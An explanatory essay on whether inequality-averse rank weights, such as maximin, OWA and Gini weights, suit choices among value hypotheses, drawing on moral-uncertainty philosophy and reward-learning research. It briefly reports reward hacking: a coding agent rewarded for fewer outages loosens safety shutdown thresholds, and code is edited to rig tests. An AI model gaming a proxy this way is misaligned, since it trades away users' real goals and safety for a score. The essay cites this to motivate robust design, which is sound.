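# Whether inequality aversion across value hypotheses is justified when only one hypothesis is true

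## The question and its setting

A value hypothesis is a possible account of what is good that is precise enough to score every option. People and machines often have to act without knowing which hypothesis is true, and philosophers and decision theorists have proposed different rules for doing so. Some rules average the scores. Others give extra weight to the lowest scores, so an option that scores terribly under one hypothesis can lose to an option with middling scores under all of them. The same weighting is familiar from the ethics of distribution, where it expresses concern for whoever ends up worst off. It is not obvious that this concern carries over to value hypotheses, because at most one of them can be true, whereas the people in a distribution all exist.

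### Value hypotheses and credences

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with an everyday case. Alice has £20, which she could spend on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Under one hypothesis they are weak and the meal is fine, while under another the nets matter far more than any dinner. Philosophers call this moral or normative uncertainty and distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which concerns what will happen.

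Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, give the situation a simple form. The agent has a set of options and a finite list of value functions v₁, v₂, … , vₙ, each of which assigns a number to every option. To each function the agent attaches a credence, the probability that this function is the correct one, and the credences c₁, c₂, … , cₙ add up to 1. The functions may differ in principle, as a utilitarian and an egalitarian one do, or only in a parameter, such as how steeply to discount the future. A decision rule then turns the whole list into one overall number for each option x. The two simplest are:

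- Expected value: c₁v₁(x) + c₂v₂(x) + … + cₙvₙ(x), the average of the scores weighted by credence.
- Maximin: the lowest score that x receives under any hypothesis with a credence above zero. The agent picks the option whose lowest score is highest.

Both rules require the hypotheses to measure value on a common scale, so that a 6 under one can be compared with a 4 under another. Dietrich and Jabarian grant that this is a strong and debatable assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the question of what could make such a comparison correct, given that at least one of the two theories being compared must be false. Some philosophers think nothing could. Others, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the exercise for a different reason. They think that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles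 and her beliefs about ordinary facts, not on her credences in moral principles. The question about rank weights arises only for those who disagree with both groups and think an agent in Alice's position should somehow take account of all the hypotheses she finds credible.

### A machine unsure what its designers meant

An AI system can be in Alice's position with regard to the people who built it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that must cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The function produces a numerical score, which the robot tries to maximise. The engineer never thinks of lava, and the training ground has none. If the robot later meets lava and takes the written reward literally, it may drive straight into it.

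Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted. A candidate reward function is likely to the extent that it gives a high score to the behaviour the written one would have produced in training. Since there was no lava in training, functions that punish lava severely fit the evidence as well as functions that ignore it. Each candidate is a value hypothesis, and the robot's inference gives it a credence. The robot then draws a sample of candidates and looks for the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. In simple grid worlds this planner reliably avoided the lava, but it did less well when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier trained without examples of lava.

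Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose not to average the candidate reward functions because a robot that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if the mean of those functions were the known truth. The spread among them then has no effect on its behaviour. They also acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

More recent systems apply the same set-up to users. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in which a language model proposes several readings of an ambiguous request and weights each by its fit with the conversation. The assistant scores possible actions under every reading and averages the results. It asks the user a question when the expected benefit of the answer, minus the bother of being asked, is greater than the expected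 benefit of acting at once. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for an assistant fine-tuned for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The method gives no extra weight to the worst reading. Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave relies mostly on plausibility. It states that someone who writes "edit my code so the tests don't fail" probably wants working code, not rigged tests, and that Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

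Engineers do not agree that uncertainty about objectives calls for a worst-case rule. The appeal of such rules owes much to experience with proxies, objectives that only approximate what somebody wants. A capable optimiser searches a huge range of strategies and tends to find ones where the proxy and the real goal diverge. In an example from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a coding agent rewarded for fewer power outages loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. When extreme errors in the proxy are common enough, further optimisation lowers the expected value of the real goal, a regime that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as actively harmful.

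A designer who doesn't trust a single objective can hedge across a set of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy over the behaviour of a reference policy, and train an agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. If the true reward is in the set, and the agent keeps to situations that the reference policy also visits, its true return will be at least as high as its worst-case return. Across five environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. This is expected of agents trained for the worst case, but Liu and colleagues also report higher average rewards over a large range of correlations. Their method includes or excludes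 reward functions without assigning them credences.

### Two options and three hypotheses

The rules conflict even in a simple hypothetical case. An agent has two options, A and B, and knows exactly what each would cause. It is unsure only how valuable those results are, and has a credence of 1/3 in each of three hypotheses about this.

| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Expected value | Lowest score |
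|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A has the higher expected value, 5 compared with 4. Maximin favours B because A could be worth 0, while B is worth 4 whichever value hypothesis is true.

Maximizing expected value can itself favor the cautious option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor, Jill, is treating a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it. Of two others, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If relief has a utility of 90, a cure 100 and death −100, the safe drug has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others 0. Jill should therefore prescribe the safe drug, even though it is certain not to be the best. Expected value favors it without any extra caution because death has such a low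 utility. It would likewise rule out A in the table if A's score under hypothesis 3 were below −3. The dispute is over whether the agent should be more cautious than that, and give a low score more weight than its size and credence already give it.

Maximin also requires more of the common scale than averaging does. Averaging requires only differences in value to be comparable across hypotheses, but any rule that gives special weight to the worst score also requires levels to be comparable, because otherwise there is no way to identify the worst score. Suppose hypothesis 3 measured value from a different zero, so both its scores rose by 5. Option A would then have 9, 6 and 5, and option B would have 4, 4 and 9. A's expected value would still be higher by exactly 1. Maximin would now select A as well, with a lowest score of 5 against 4, even though B would beat A by the same margin under hypothesis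 3 as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had this problem with their robot. Its cautious route depended on where they put the zero, so they had to choose a reference point by hand.

### Rank weights among people

Maximin is an extreme rule. A milder rule counts every score but gives the low ones more weight, usually through rank weights, which are attached to positions (worst, second worst and so on) regardless of who or what occupies them. Welfare economists developed such weights for people. They rank the members of a group from worst off to best off and count a benefit to someone near the bottom for more than the same benefit to someone near the top. If two people trade places, their evaluation of the distribution stays the same.

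Lara Buchak defends a view of this kind in *Relative Priority*. She argues that the good of the relatively worse off matters more to the overall good because they are relatively worse off. Her view is averse to inequality only because of this extra weight. She does not hold that inequality, or having less than others, is bad in itself.

The appeal of this is easy to see if the columns of the table are three patients and A and B are two ways of running a clinic. A produces more total benefit, 15 units against 12. But many people would choose B, because the third patient, who gets nothing under A while the first gets 9, has a stronger complaint than anyone would have under B.

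### The puzzle

When the columns are hypotheses again, only one of them is real. If hypothesis 1 is true, A is worth 9, and the 0 never occurs. If hypothesis 3 is true, A is worth 0, and the 9 and the 6 are only what A would have been worth if a different hypothesis had been true. In neither case does anybody receive 0 while somebody else receives 9. Hypothesis 3 itself has no welfare, so it loses nothing when the agent picks an option that scores badly under it.

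There is therefore no obvious counterpart to the third patient who could complain. But B still has some appeal, because an agent that picks A accepts a one-in-three chance of having done something worthless when it could have had 4 for certain. Many thoughtful people would hesitate to do that. The question is what kind of reason they have for hesitating, and whether it is related to the reason for favouring the worst-off patient.

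John Harsanyi and John Rawls both asked what a person would choose for a society without knowing which of its members they would turn out to be. Harsanyi answered with an expected-utility rule and Rawls with maximin. As Dietrich and Jabarian point out, not knowing who one will be has the same formal structure as not knowing which value function is correct, so one can reread the dispute as one about value hypotheses. One might use this parallel to dissolve the puzzle, but it leaves out a difference between the cases. After Rawls's chooser learns who they are, the other members of society still live with the results of the choice, whereas once an agent learns which hypothesis is true, the scores under the others describe nobody's situation.

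### Before and after the uncertainty

Economists and philosophers call this the difference between judging an option ex ante, by its prospects before the uncertainty resolves, and judging it ex post, by its final results.

Between people, ex ante and ex post equality can diverge. Suppose one coin toss gives 10 to one of two people and 0 to the other, while a second toss gives both of them 10 or both of them 0. Each person's expected value is 5 under either toss, so the two tosses are equally equal ex ante. Ex post, the first always leaves one person with 10 and the other with 0, while the second always leaves them equal. Alex Voorhoeve discusses a pair of prospects like this and notes that an egalitarian who cares about equal outcomes should prefer the one that guarantees them. Real policies can raise the same issue. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012)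 describes choices, including some in public health, where one alternative has a somewhat higher expected value for each person and the other does substantially more for those who end up worst off.

Ex ante, option A in the table has three possible values, 9, 6 and 0. Ex post, it has only one value, so no inequality remains, whereas the inequality among the patients did remain.

Three motives might still lead an agent to give the low scores more weight. The first is fairness, which would apply if the agent owed something to whoever or whatever does worst, as the clinic does to its third patient. The second is risk aversion about value, a preference for a sure amount of value over a gamble with the same expected value. It would apply even if the credences of 1/3 were well founded. The third is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, which would apply if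 those credences were little more than guesses.

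## How rank weights are computed over value hypotheses

Whichever of these motives an agent has, the arithmetic can be the same. Take an option's scores under all n hypotheses and sort them from lowest to highest, so that s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. Then choose weights w₁, w₂, … , wₙ, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The option's overall score is:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weight w₁ always goes to the lowest score and wₙ to the highest, so the same hypothesis can get w₁ for one option and wₙ for another.

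### One formula from two fields

Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, proposed this formula, usually shortened to OWA, for combining several criteria into one decision. It covers the range between requiring an option to satisfy every criterion and requiring it to satisfy at least one. Yager sorted the scores from highest to lowest. Sorting them from lowest to highest, as here and in *On linear combinations of binomial OWA functions* (Bortot and Marques Pereira, 2024), only reverses the list of weights.

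Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, had already developed the formula in welfare economics to measure inequality in people's incomes or welfare levels. It is now known as the generalized Gini welfare function, and it is OWA with the added condition that the weights are positive and fall strictly from the worst-off position to the best-off. OWA in general also allows weights that rise, which suit an optimist, and zero weights, which ignore some positions.

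The formula is the same whatever its entries stand for. In *LEMUR* (2026), a method for training agents on the preferences of several teachers, the entries are the teachers' utilities, and the function measures how well a compromise policy serves the teachers jointly. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are an agent's returns on several objectives. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) replaces teachers or objectives with possible worlds and treats the formula as a rule for individual choice. This case is the closest of the three to value hypotheses, because only one possible world is actual.

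### The transfer principle

The case for falling weights among people rests on the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. Suppose an amount δ moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order. The total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks. According to the principle, the new distribution is better.

To see why falling weights satisfy it, let the recipient be in position i and the donor in a higher position j, and let the transfer δ be small enough that nobody's rank changes. The recipient's gain adds wᵢδ to the overall score and the donor's loss subtracts wⱼδ, so the net change is (wᵢ − wⱼ)δ, which is positive exactly when the lower position has the larger weight. A larger transfer, in which the recipient overtakes some third person, can be broken into a series of small ones.

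*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) pairs this condition on transfers with two others. Efficiency requires the overall score to rise when somebody gains and nobody loses, which positive weights guarantee. Impartiality requires the score to stay the same when people swap places, which sorting guarantees. A plain sum is also efficient and impartial, but it does not respond to transfers.

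No value passes from one hypothesis to another, so the principle can only be used to compare options. Option A from the earlier table scores 9, 6 and 0. A variant that scores 8, 6 and 1 does one unit worse under hypothesis 1 and one unit better under hypothesis 3. Any set of weights that falls from the lowest score to the highest ranks the variant above option A.

### From the plain mean to maximin

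The best-known falling weights are those behind the ordinary Gini coefficient. For n positions, position i counted from the bottom gets (2(n − i) + 1)/n². With three positions the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Option A then scores:

(5/9 × 0) + (3/9 × 6) + (1/9 × 9) = 2 + 1 = 3

Option B scores 4 under every hypothesis, so its overall score is 4 whatever the weights. Option A beats B on expected value, 5 to 4, but falls behind B when the rank weights are applied.

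The Gini coefficient also gives the score of 3. The coefficient is the average gap between two entries divided by twice the mean entry, where the average covers all ordered pairs, including each entry paired with itself. For A, the nine gaps add up to 36, so the average gap is 4 and the coefficient is 4/10, or 0.4. The rank-weighted score is the mean multiplied by one minus the coefficient, which gives 5 × 0.6 = 3. One can read this as a penalty for unevenness. A loses two of its five units because its scores are spread out, so it ranks equally with an option worth 3 under every hypothesis.

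The choice of weights determines how much average value to give up for a more equal result across hypotheses. The five sets of weights below, applied to the same two options, range from the plain mean to maximin.

| Weights (worst, middle, best) | Score of A | Score of B | Orness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (plain mean) | 5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 | 4 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 (Gini) | 3 | 4 | 0.28 |
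| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 1, 0, 0 (maximin) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Orness is Yager's index of where a set of weights lies between the minimum (0) and the maximum (1). Belles-Sampera, Merigó and colleagues (2012) point out in *The connection between distortion risk measures and ordered weighted averaging operators* that it is the score the weights give to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The plain mean always has an orness of 0.5.

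A's score falls with each row of the table, which illustrates a general result that Bortot and Marques Pereira cite. One set of weights never gives any option a higher score than another set does if and only if its running totals, added up from the worst position, are at least as large at every position. In the second row, moving only a ninth of the weight from the best position to the worst brings A level with B.

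The last two rows violate the efficiency condition because they give the best position zero weight. Raising A's 9 to 900 would not change its overall score. An agent that wants every improvement to raise the overall score must give the best position a positive weight.

### Whether levels are comparable

Sorting the entries requires comparing levels, not just differences. With patients, this is often difficult, but it is usually clear what the comparison means, since a doctor can compare how ill two people are. MacAskill and colleagues call the requirement level-comparability when it applies to theories, and they leave it out of their book.

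Softer rank weights still depend on score levels, as maximin does. Suppose every score under hypothesis 3 rises by 10. A now has 9, 6 and 10, while B has 4, 4 and 14. The expected values are 8.33 and 7.33, so the gap is still 1. With Gini weights, however, A scores 7.44 and B 5.11, so the choice switches back to A. A rise of only 2.25 would make them tie. The choice changes because the scores under hypothesis 3 change rank. A's score there used to be its worst, with a weight of 5/9. Now both options score best under hypothesis 3, so those scores get a weight of 1/9.

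TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call a decision rule bonus invariant if adding a constant to every entry in one column never changes its recommendation. Maximin is not bonus invariant, and neither is any rule with falling rank weights. This is desirable when the columns represent people. If the third patient receives 10 units of benefit from another clinic, that patient is no longer the worst off, and this clinic can reasonably attend more to the other two. It is harder to defend when the columns represent hypotheses. Suppose only hypothesis 3 counts the beauty of distant galaxies, which is worth 10 whatever the agent does. It is odd for this bonus to reduce hypothesis 3's influence on a choice between A and B, since neither option affects a galaxy. Somebody who is cautious about the total amount of value in the world might accept the result, much as a person with savings can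 afford a bigger gamble. But then the agent must estimate that total under every hypothesis, as well as what its own options would add.

Engineers face a version of this problem when they combine several learned reward models, each of which scores an AI system's answers on its own scale. In experiments with five such models, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) standardises each model's scores before combining them, by subtracting the model's running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. The scores can then be sorted together, but only by a convention that sets the zero of each scale at that model's recent average score.

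The convention can decide the outcome even when we have learned nothing new about the options or the hypotheses. If we subtract each hypothesis's average over the two options from its scores in the original table, leaving the units alone, A's scores become 2.5, 1 and −2, and B's become −2.5, −1 and 2. With Gini weights, A gets −0.5 and B gets −1.5, so A wins.

Dietrich and Jabarian think value comparisons are easier to justify among theories of a similar type, such as egalitarian theories that differ only in how inequality-averse they are. Some sceptics doubt that values can be compared at all between theories as different as Kantianism and utilitarianism. Tarsney sets out to answer them in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*.

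### Whether the number of entries is fixed

The number of hypotheses on a list depends on how finely someone draws the distinctions between them, whereas describing one of a clinic's three patients twice doesn't add a fourth patient. Utilitarianism might be one entry, or two if the agent separates versions that disagree only about cases it will never meet.

Suppose the agent splits hypothesis 1 into two variants that give identical scores to A and B. A's scores are now 9, 9, 6 and 0, and B's are four 4s. The Gini weights for four positions are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so A scores:

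(7/16 × 0) + (5/16 × 6) + (3/16 × 9) + (1/16 × 9) = 66/16 = 4.125

A's score has risen from 3 to 4.125, and A now beats B. If the agent had split hypothesis 3 instead, A would have had 9, 6, 0 and 0, and its score would have dropped to 1.69. The agent, or whoever writes its list of hypotheses, could therefore make either option win by choosing which hypothesis to split, without changing its mind about anything that matters to the choice.

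The Gini weights do handle a different kind of duplication, in which every entry is copied the same number of times. Measures of this family satisfy Dalton's principle of populations, which *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) describes as invariance to an identical replication of the population. Doubling every entry in A gives two 9s, two 6s and two 0s, and the six-place Gini weights again give 3. This invariance is desirable when comparing a small country with a large one that has the same pattern of incomes, but it doesn't help when only one hypothesis splits, because that changes the proportions.

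Splitting a hypothesis changes the result because each entry on the list gets a share of the weight merely for being an entry, not because the rule is cautious. Maximin is cautious but unaffected, since a duplicate never changes the lowest score. The plain unweighted mean involves no caution, yet splitting hypothesis 1 raises A's mean from 5 to 6. Expected value avoids the problem because the two variants would divide the original credence of 1/3 between them.

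### Whether credences matter

The OWA formula does not use credences. If hypothesis 1 has a credence of 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, A's expected value is 8.88, more than twice B's. A's rank-weighted score is still 3, however, and B still scores higher. A's score would also be 3 if hypothesis 3, under which A is worthless, had the 0.98 credence instead.

When the weights are applied to people, ignoring identity is just the impartiality condition. The clinic's third patient counts as much as the first, and the doctors haven't wrongly left out some other number attached to each patient. With hypotheses, the weights do leave out such a number, the agent's credence in each one. MacAskill and colleagues argue that what an agent should do depends on its credences in the theories as well as on how good each option is according to each theory. Under OWA, a hypothesis that the agent thinks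 is almost certainly false has as much influence as the one it believes, until the agent removes it from the list.

The transfer principle goes wrong for the same reason. With equal credences, moving a unit from a high score to a low one makes the scores more even without changing the expected value. But when the credences are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the move can lower the expected value by almost a full unit, as it does in the variant of A that scores 8, 6 and 1, which has an expected value of 7.91. OWA with Gini weights still ranks this variant above A, by 3.44 to 3, even though it gives up a unit under the hypothesis with credence 0.98 to gain one under a hypothesis with credence 0.01.

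An agent without meaningful credences would lose nothing by using a formula that ignores them, and one can also read falling rank weights as a worst case over a set of priors. An agent that does have credences needs a formula that takes them into account.

### Weighting by rank and by credence

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, introduces the risk-weighted rule with a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. To find its expected utility, one can start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. The worker is certain of at least 1, has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. The total is 4.01,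 slightly better than the job.

Buchak instead passes each of those probabilities through a function r before multiplying. The function never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it represents how much the worker cares about benefits that arrive only in the better cases. With r(p) = p², an 80% chance counts as 0.64 and a 30% chance as 0.09. The start-up falls to 3.10, so the stable job ranks higher. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the rule is formally identical to one John Quiggin published in 1982, though Quiggin meant to describe how people choose and Buchak means to say how they may rationally choose.

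For value hypotheses, sort an option's scores as before and let Cᵢ be the total credence of the hypotheses in position i and above. The risk-weighted score is:

s₁ + r(C₂)(s₂ − s₁) + r(C₃)(s₃ − s₂) + … + r(Cₙ)(sₙ − sₙ₋₁)

Collecting the terms for each score gives position i a weight of r(Cᵢ) − r(Cᵢ₊₁), with Cₙ₊₁ set to 0. These are also rank weights, but their size depends on the credences. If r(p) = p, the weights equal the credences and the rule is expected value.

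With equal credences and r(p) = p², A's score is (4/9 × 6) + (1/9 × 3) = 3. This matches the Gini result because both methods give a weight of 1 − 4/9 = 5/9 to the worst position, 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9 to the middle one and 1/9 to the best. Squaring the cumulative credence reproduces the Gini weights for any number of equally credible hypotheses.

Splitting hypothesis 1 now changes nothing. Its two variants have a credence of 1/6 each, so the total credence in a score of 9 is still 1/3 and A still scores 3. Easwaran's version makes this explicit by merging outcomes of equal utility before calculating anything. Changing the credences in the hypotheses does change the scores. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the three hypotheses, A scores (0.64 × 6) + (0.25 × 3) = 4.59 and beats B. With credences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, A scores 8.76, close to its expected value of 8.88, and the rule no longer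 ranks the variant with scores of 8, 6 and 1 above A, because that variant gets 7.82.

A list of rank weights determines r at only some points. Three weights, for example, fix its value only at 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent must fill in the rest. Belles-Sampera and colleagues describe a 1997 operator by Vicenç Torra that does so with a function through the known points. The choice of function can change an option's score. At credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 4.59 if the function is p² and 4.83 if straight lines join the points.

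Robotics researchers have applied a rule of this kind to actual value hypotheses. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) describes an agent that learns from demonstrations but remains unsure which reward function the demonstrator had. The agent trades off its expected return against its conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the worst share of the probability, say the worst half. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to problems with continuous states and actions. For option A with equal credences, the worst half of the probability consists of hypothesis 3 and half of hypothesis 2, and the average over it is 2. An agent that weighted this average and the expected value of 5 equally would score A at 3.5 and choose B. This is the risk-weighted rule with an r that rises three times as fast above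 1/2 as below it.

The repair makes it harder to interpret the weights as expressing fairness. Swapping A's scores under hypotheses 1 and 3, with the credences kept at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, puts the 0 under the most likely hypothesis and lowers A's risk-weighted score from 4.59 to 1.62. If the hypotheses were patients in a clinic, this would amount to counting one patient for more than another, which the impartiality condition forbids.

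The new rule is still sensitive to the level of each hypothesis's scores. Easwaran shows that rescaling all utilities together, or shifting them all by the same amount, never changes which gamble the rule ranks higher. Shifting the scores under only one hypothesis can still change the ranking. With equal credences and 10 added to every score under hypothesis 3, the risk-weighted scores of A and B are again 7.44 and 5.11.

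## Why unequal outcomes are unfair among people, and what changes with hypotheses

The clinic's third patient, who gets nothing while the first gets 9, has a complaint, and putting extra weight on the lowest position is a way of responding to it. Whether a value hypothesis can take that patient's place in the argument depends on the basis of the complaint. In *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) offer an answer they call the Competing Claims View. A person has a claim only when a choice affects her interests. Her claim to an option is stronger the more she would benefit from it and the worse off she is than the people whose interests conflict with hers. On this view, inequality matters because it strengthens the claims of whoever has less, not because it is bad in itself.

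### The fairness argument in premises

Written out, the argument for giving the worst-off person extra weight has four premises:

1. Several subjects: the choice concerns at least two individuals, each of whom can fare well or badly.
2. Stakes: the choice makes a difference to how each of them fares.
3. Conflict: their claims compete, because no option gives each of them what is best for her.
4. Disadvantage: one of them ends up worse off than another whose claim competes with hers.

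If all four hold, the worse-off person has a stronger claim to a unit of benefit than the better-off person does, and a fair chooser gives benefits to the worse-off person more weight.

Unequal outcomes usually come with a conflict, so the conflict premise is easy to overlook. *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off at the Expense* (Rowe 2019) describes a case where outcomes can be unequal without a conflict. Two children, Ann and Bill, will go blind without treatment. Each can have either partial sight for certain, worth 0.8, or an even gamble between blindness, worth 0.65, and full sight, worth 1, which averages 0.825. The gambles are independent, and what one child receives doesn't limit what the other can receive. If both take the gamble, there is an even chance that one ends up blind and the other sighted. Rowe would still give both of them the gamble, because neither child's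 good luck makes the other worse off. In Rowe's view, a complaint of unfairness in such cases requires both inequality and one person gaining at the other's expense.

Rank weights rely on the comparative form of the disadvantage premise, and they require several subjects because a single subject can't be ranked against anyone. By contrast, Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, holds that we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are in absolute terms, rather than relative to others. Mountaineers find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, and would do so even if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to a badly off person would matter just as much if nobody were better off.

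The two views often recommend the same thing, so they are easy to confuse. If the clinic's numbers are the patients' levels of well-being, A leaves them at 9, 6 and 0, and B leaves all three at 4. Gini weights favour B, by 4 to 3. One can represent the Priority View by adding up the square roots of the levels, so that each further unit counts for less. That also favours B, by 6 to 5.45. If all three patients had started 100 units better off, Gini weights would still favour B, by 104 to 103, because the gaps between the patients would be the same. The square roots would now favour A, by 30.74 to 30.59, because nobody at 100 is badly off. So a person who cares only about absolute levels has no reason to use rank weights, even when they favour the option she prefers.

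### One person at risk and two people with different fates

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argue against the Priority View by comparing one person's possible futures with the lives of different people. This comparison is directly relevant to value hypotheses because a person will live only one of her possible futures, just as only one hypothesis is true.

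A healthy young adult learns that she will soon develop one of two impairments, with an even chance of each. The slight one would make it difficult to walk more than two kilometres. The very severe one would confine her to bed, though with help she could sit in a chair for part of the day. She can have only one of two treatments, and must take it before anybody knows which impairment she will develop. Each treatment helps with only one impairment. One would improve the very severe impairment to a severe one, in which she could sit up unaided all day but would still need help to move about. The other would cure the slight impairment.

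She is indifferent between the treatments, as people in surveys tend to be, so on a standard measure of utility both treatments are equally good for her in expectation. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a morally motivated stranger could reasonably share her indifference if the stranger sets aside how anyone else fares. A prioritarian can't share it, because the same gain counts for more if she is in the worse condition. The prioritarian may even have to choose the treatment for the very severe impairment when she would rationally prefer the other one.

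In another case, a group of people with the same preferences takes her place. Half of them will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one, and the stranger must give them all the same treatment. Here Otsuka and Voorhoeve no longer think indifference between the treatments is reasonable. They think the stranger should treat the very severe impairment, and survey respondents agree.

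To see how this bears on rank weights, take some invented utilities: 0.3 for the very severe impairment, 0.4 for the severe one, 0.9 for the slight one and 1 for full health. Either treatment then adds 0.1 for whoever benefits, and both give the young adult an expected utility of 0.65. With two people, one with the very severe impairment and one with the slight one, both treatments produce a total of 1.3. Gini weights of 3/4 for the worse-off person and 1/4 for the better-off person favor treating the very severe impairment, by 0.525 to 0.475. If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, these weights are appropriate for the two people but not for one person's two possible futures.

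The two cases differ in how the choice can be justified to whoever loses. If the stranger chooses the cure and the young adult develops the very severe impairment, the stranger can tell her that the cure was as good a bet for her as the alternative, and that she was the one who stood to gain from it. In the group, a person with the very severe impairment had no prospect of benefiting from the cure, so the stranger can only point to somebody else's gain. Philosophers call this fact about groups the separateness of persons, and the corresponding fact about a single life the unity of the individual.

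Otsuka and Voorhoeve make the same point with a family, adapting an example of Thomas Nagel's. A parent must choose between the city, which would be better for a disabled child, and the suburbs, which would be better for an able-bodied child by a larger margin. A parent with two children, one disabled and one able-bodied, has a stronger reason to choose the city than a parent with one child who has an even chance of being disabled. If the only child turns out to be disabled, the parent can say that choosing the suburbs was a gamble made for that same child's benefit.

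Otsuka and Voorhoeve also have an argument for readers who want some extra caution even for the young adult. Suppose that, by a prioritarian's own weights, the possible gain in a gamble for one person only just justifies the possible loss. Now suppose the gain goes to one person and the loss to another. They believe the loss then has greater moral weight, so the gain no longer justifies it. A theory whose weights depend only on each person's absolute level gives the loss the same weight in both cases.

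### People who share a risk

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey found that some egalitarian views also miss the shift. In their example, Albert and Bob both have a visual impairment that leaves them at 0.8, on a scale where full sight is worth 1. A stranger can either intervene to keep both at 0.8 or do nothing, in which case one of two equally likely outcomes will occur. In the first version, Albert either gains full sight or drops to, say, 0.7, while Bob stays at 0.8. In the second, either Bob gains full sight or Albert drops to 0.7. A stranger who does nothing in the first version can tell Albert, "I did the best I could for you". In the second, doing nothing exposes Albert to a risk for Bob's sake, and Albert is certain to end up worse off than Bob.

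Yet in both versions, either one person ends up at 1 and the other at 0.8, or one ends up at 0.7 and the other at 0.8. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that a concern for unequal outcomes alone gives no reason to treat the versions differently. Rank weights on outcomes don't distinguish them either. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, doing nothing has an average score of 0.7875 in both versions, just below the 0.8 for intervening. If the weights apply to each person's expected level instead, doing nothing scores 0.8125 when Albert has the whole gamble and 0.7875 when he faces only the loss. Even among people, then, fairness depends not only on the final outcomes but also on who bore which risk and for whose benefit.

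Expected levels also omit how people actually fare, which can differ even when they face exactly the same risk. Parfit imagines that one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other at 80, with an even chance of either arrangement. We could raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. The second act is slightly better in expectation for both men, 50.5 against 50, so beforehand their interests coincide. But it is certain to leave one of them at 10. Prioritarians and egalitarians both choose to help the man at 10.

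Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, defend a similar verdict. They argue that when one person will do well if the other does badly, their interests can conflict ex post even if they do not conflict ex ante. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, adds that expected utility is a good guide when the chooser has nothing better, but that here she does, because she already knows she would help whoever she learnt was badly off and can act on that knowledge now. Equal chances may still matter. In their 2012 article, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey grant that a lottery between two patients can be fairer in one respect than a fixed and slightly less unequal result, a point familiar from Peter Diamond's lottery example.

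### Whether extra weight holds for one person

Much of this depends on the verdict that a stranger may simply follow the young adult's expected utility. Algander and Reisner (2016), in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, object that this verdict assumes what is in dispute. The surveys suggest that the two treatments are equally good for her. Concluding that a stranger may choose either requires a further premise, that morality agrees with prudence when only one person is affected, which prioritarians deny.

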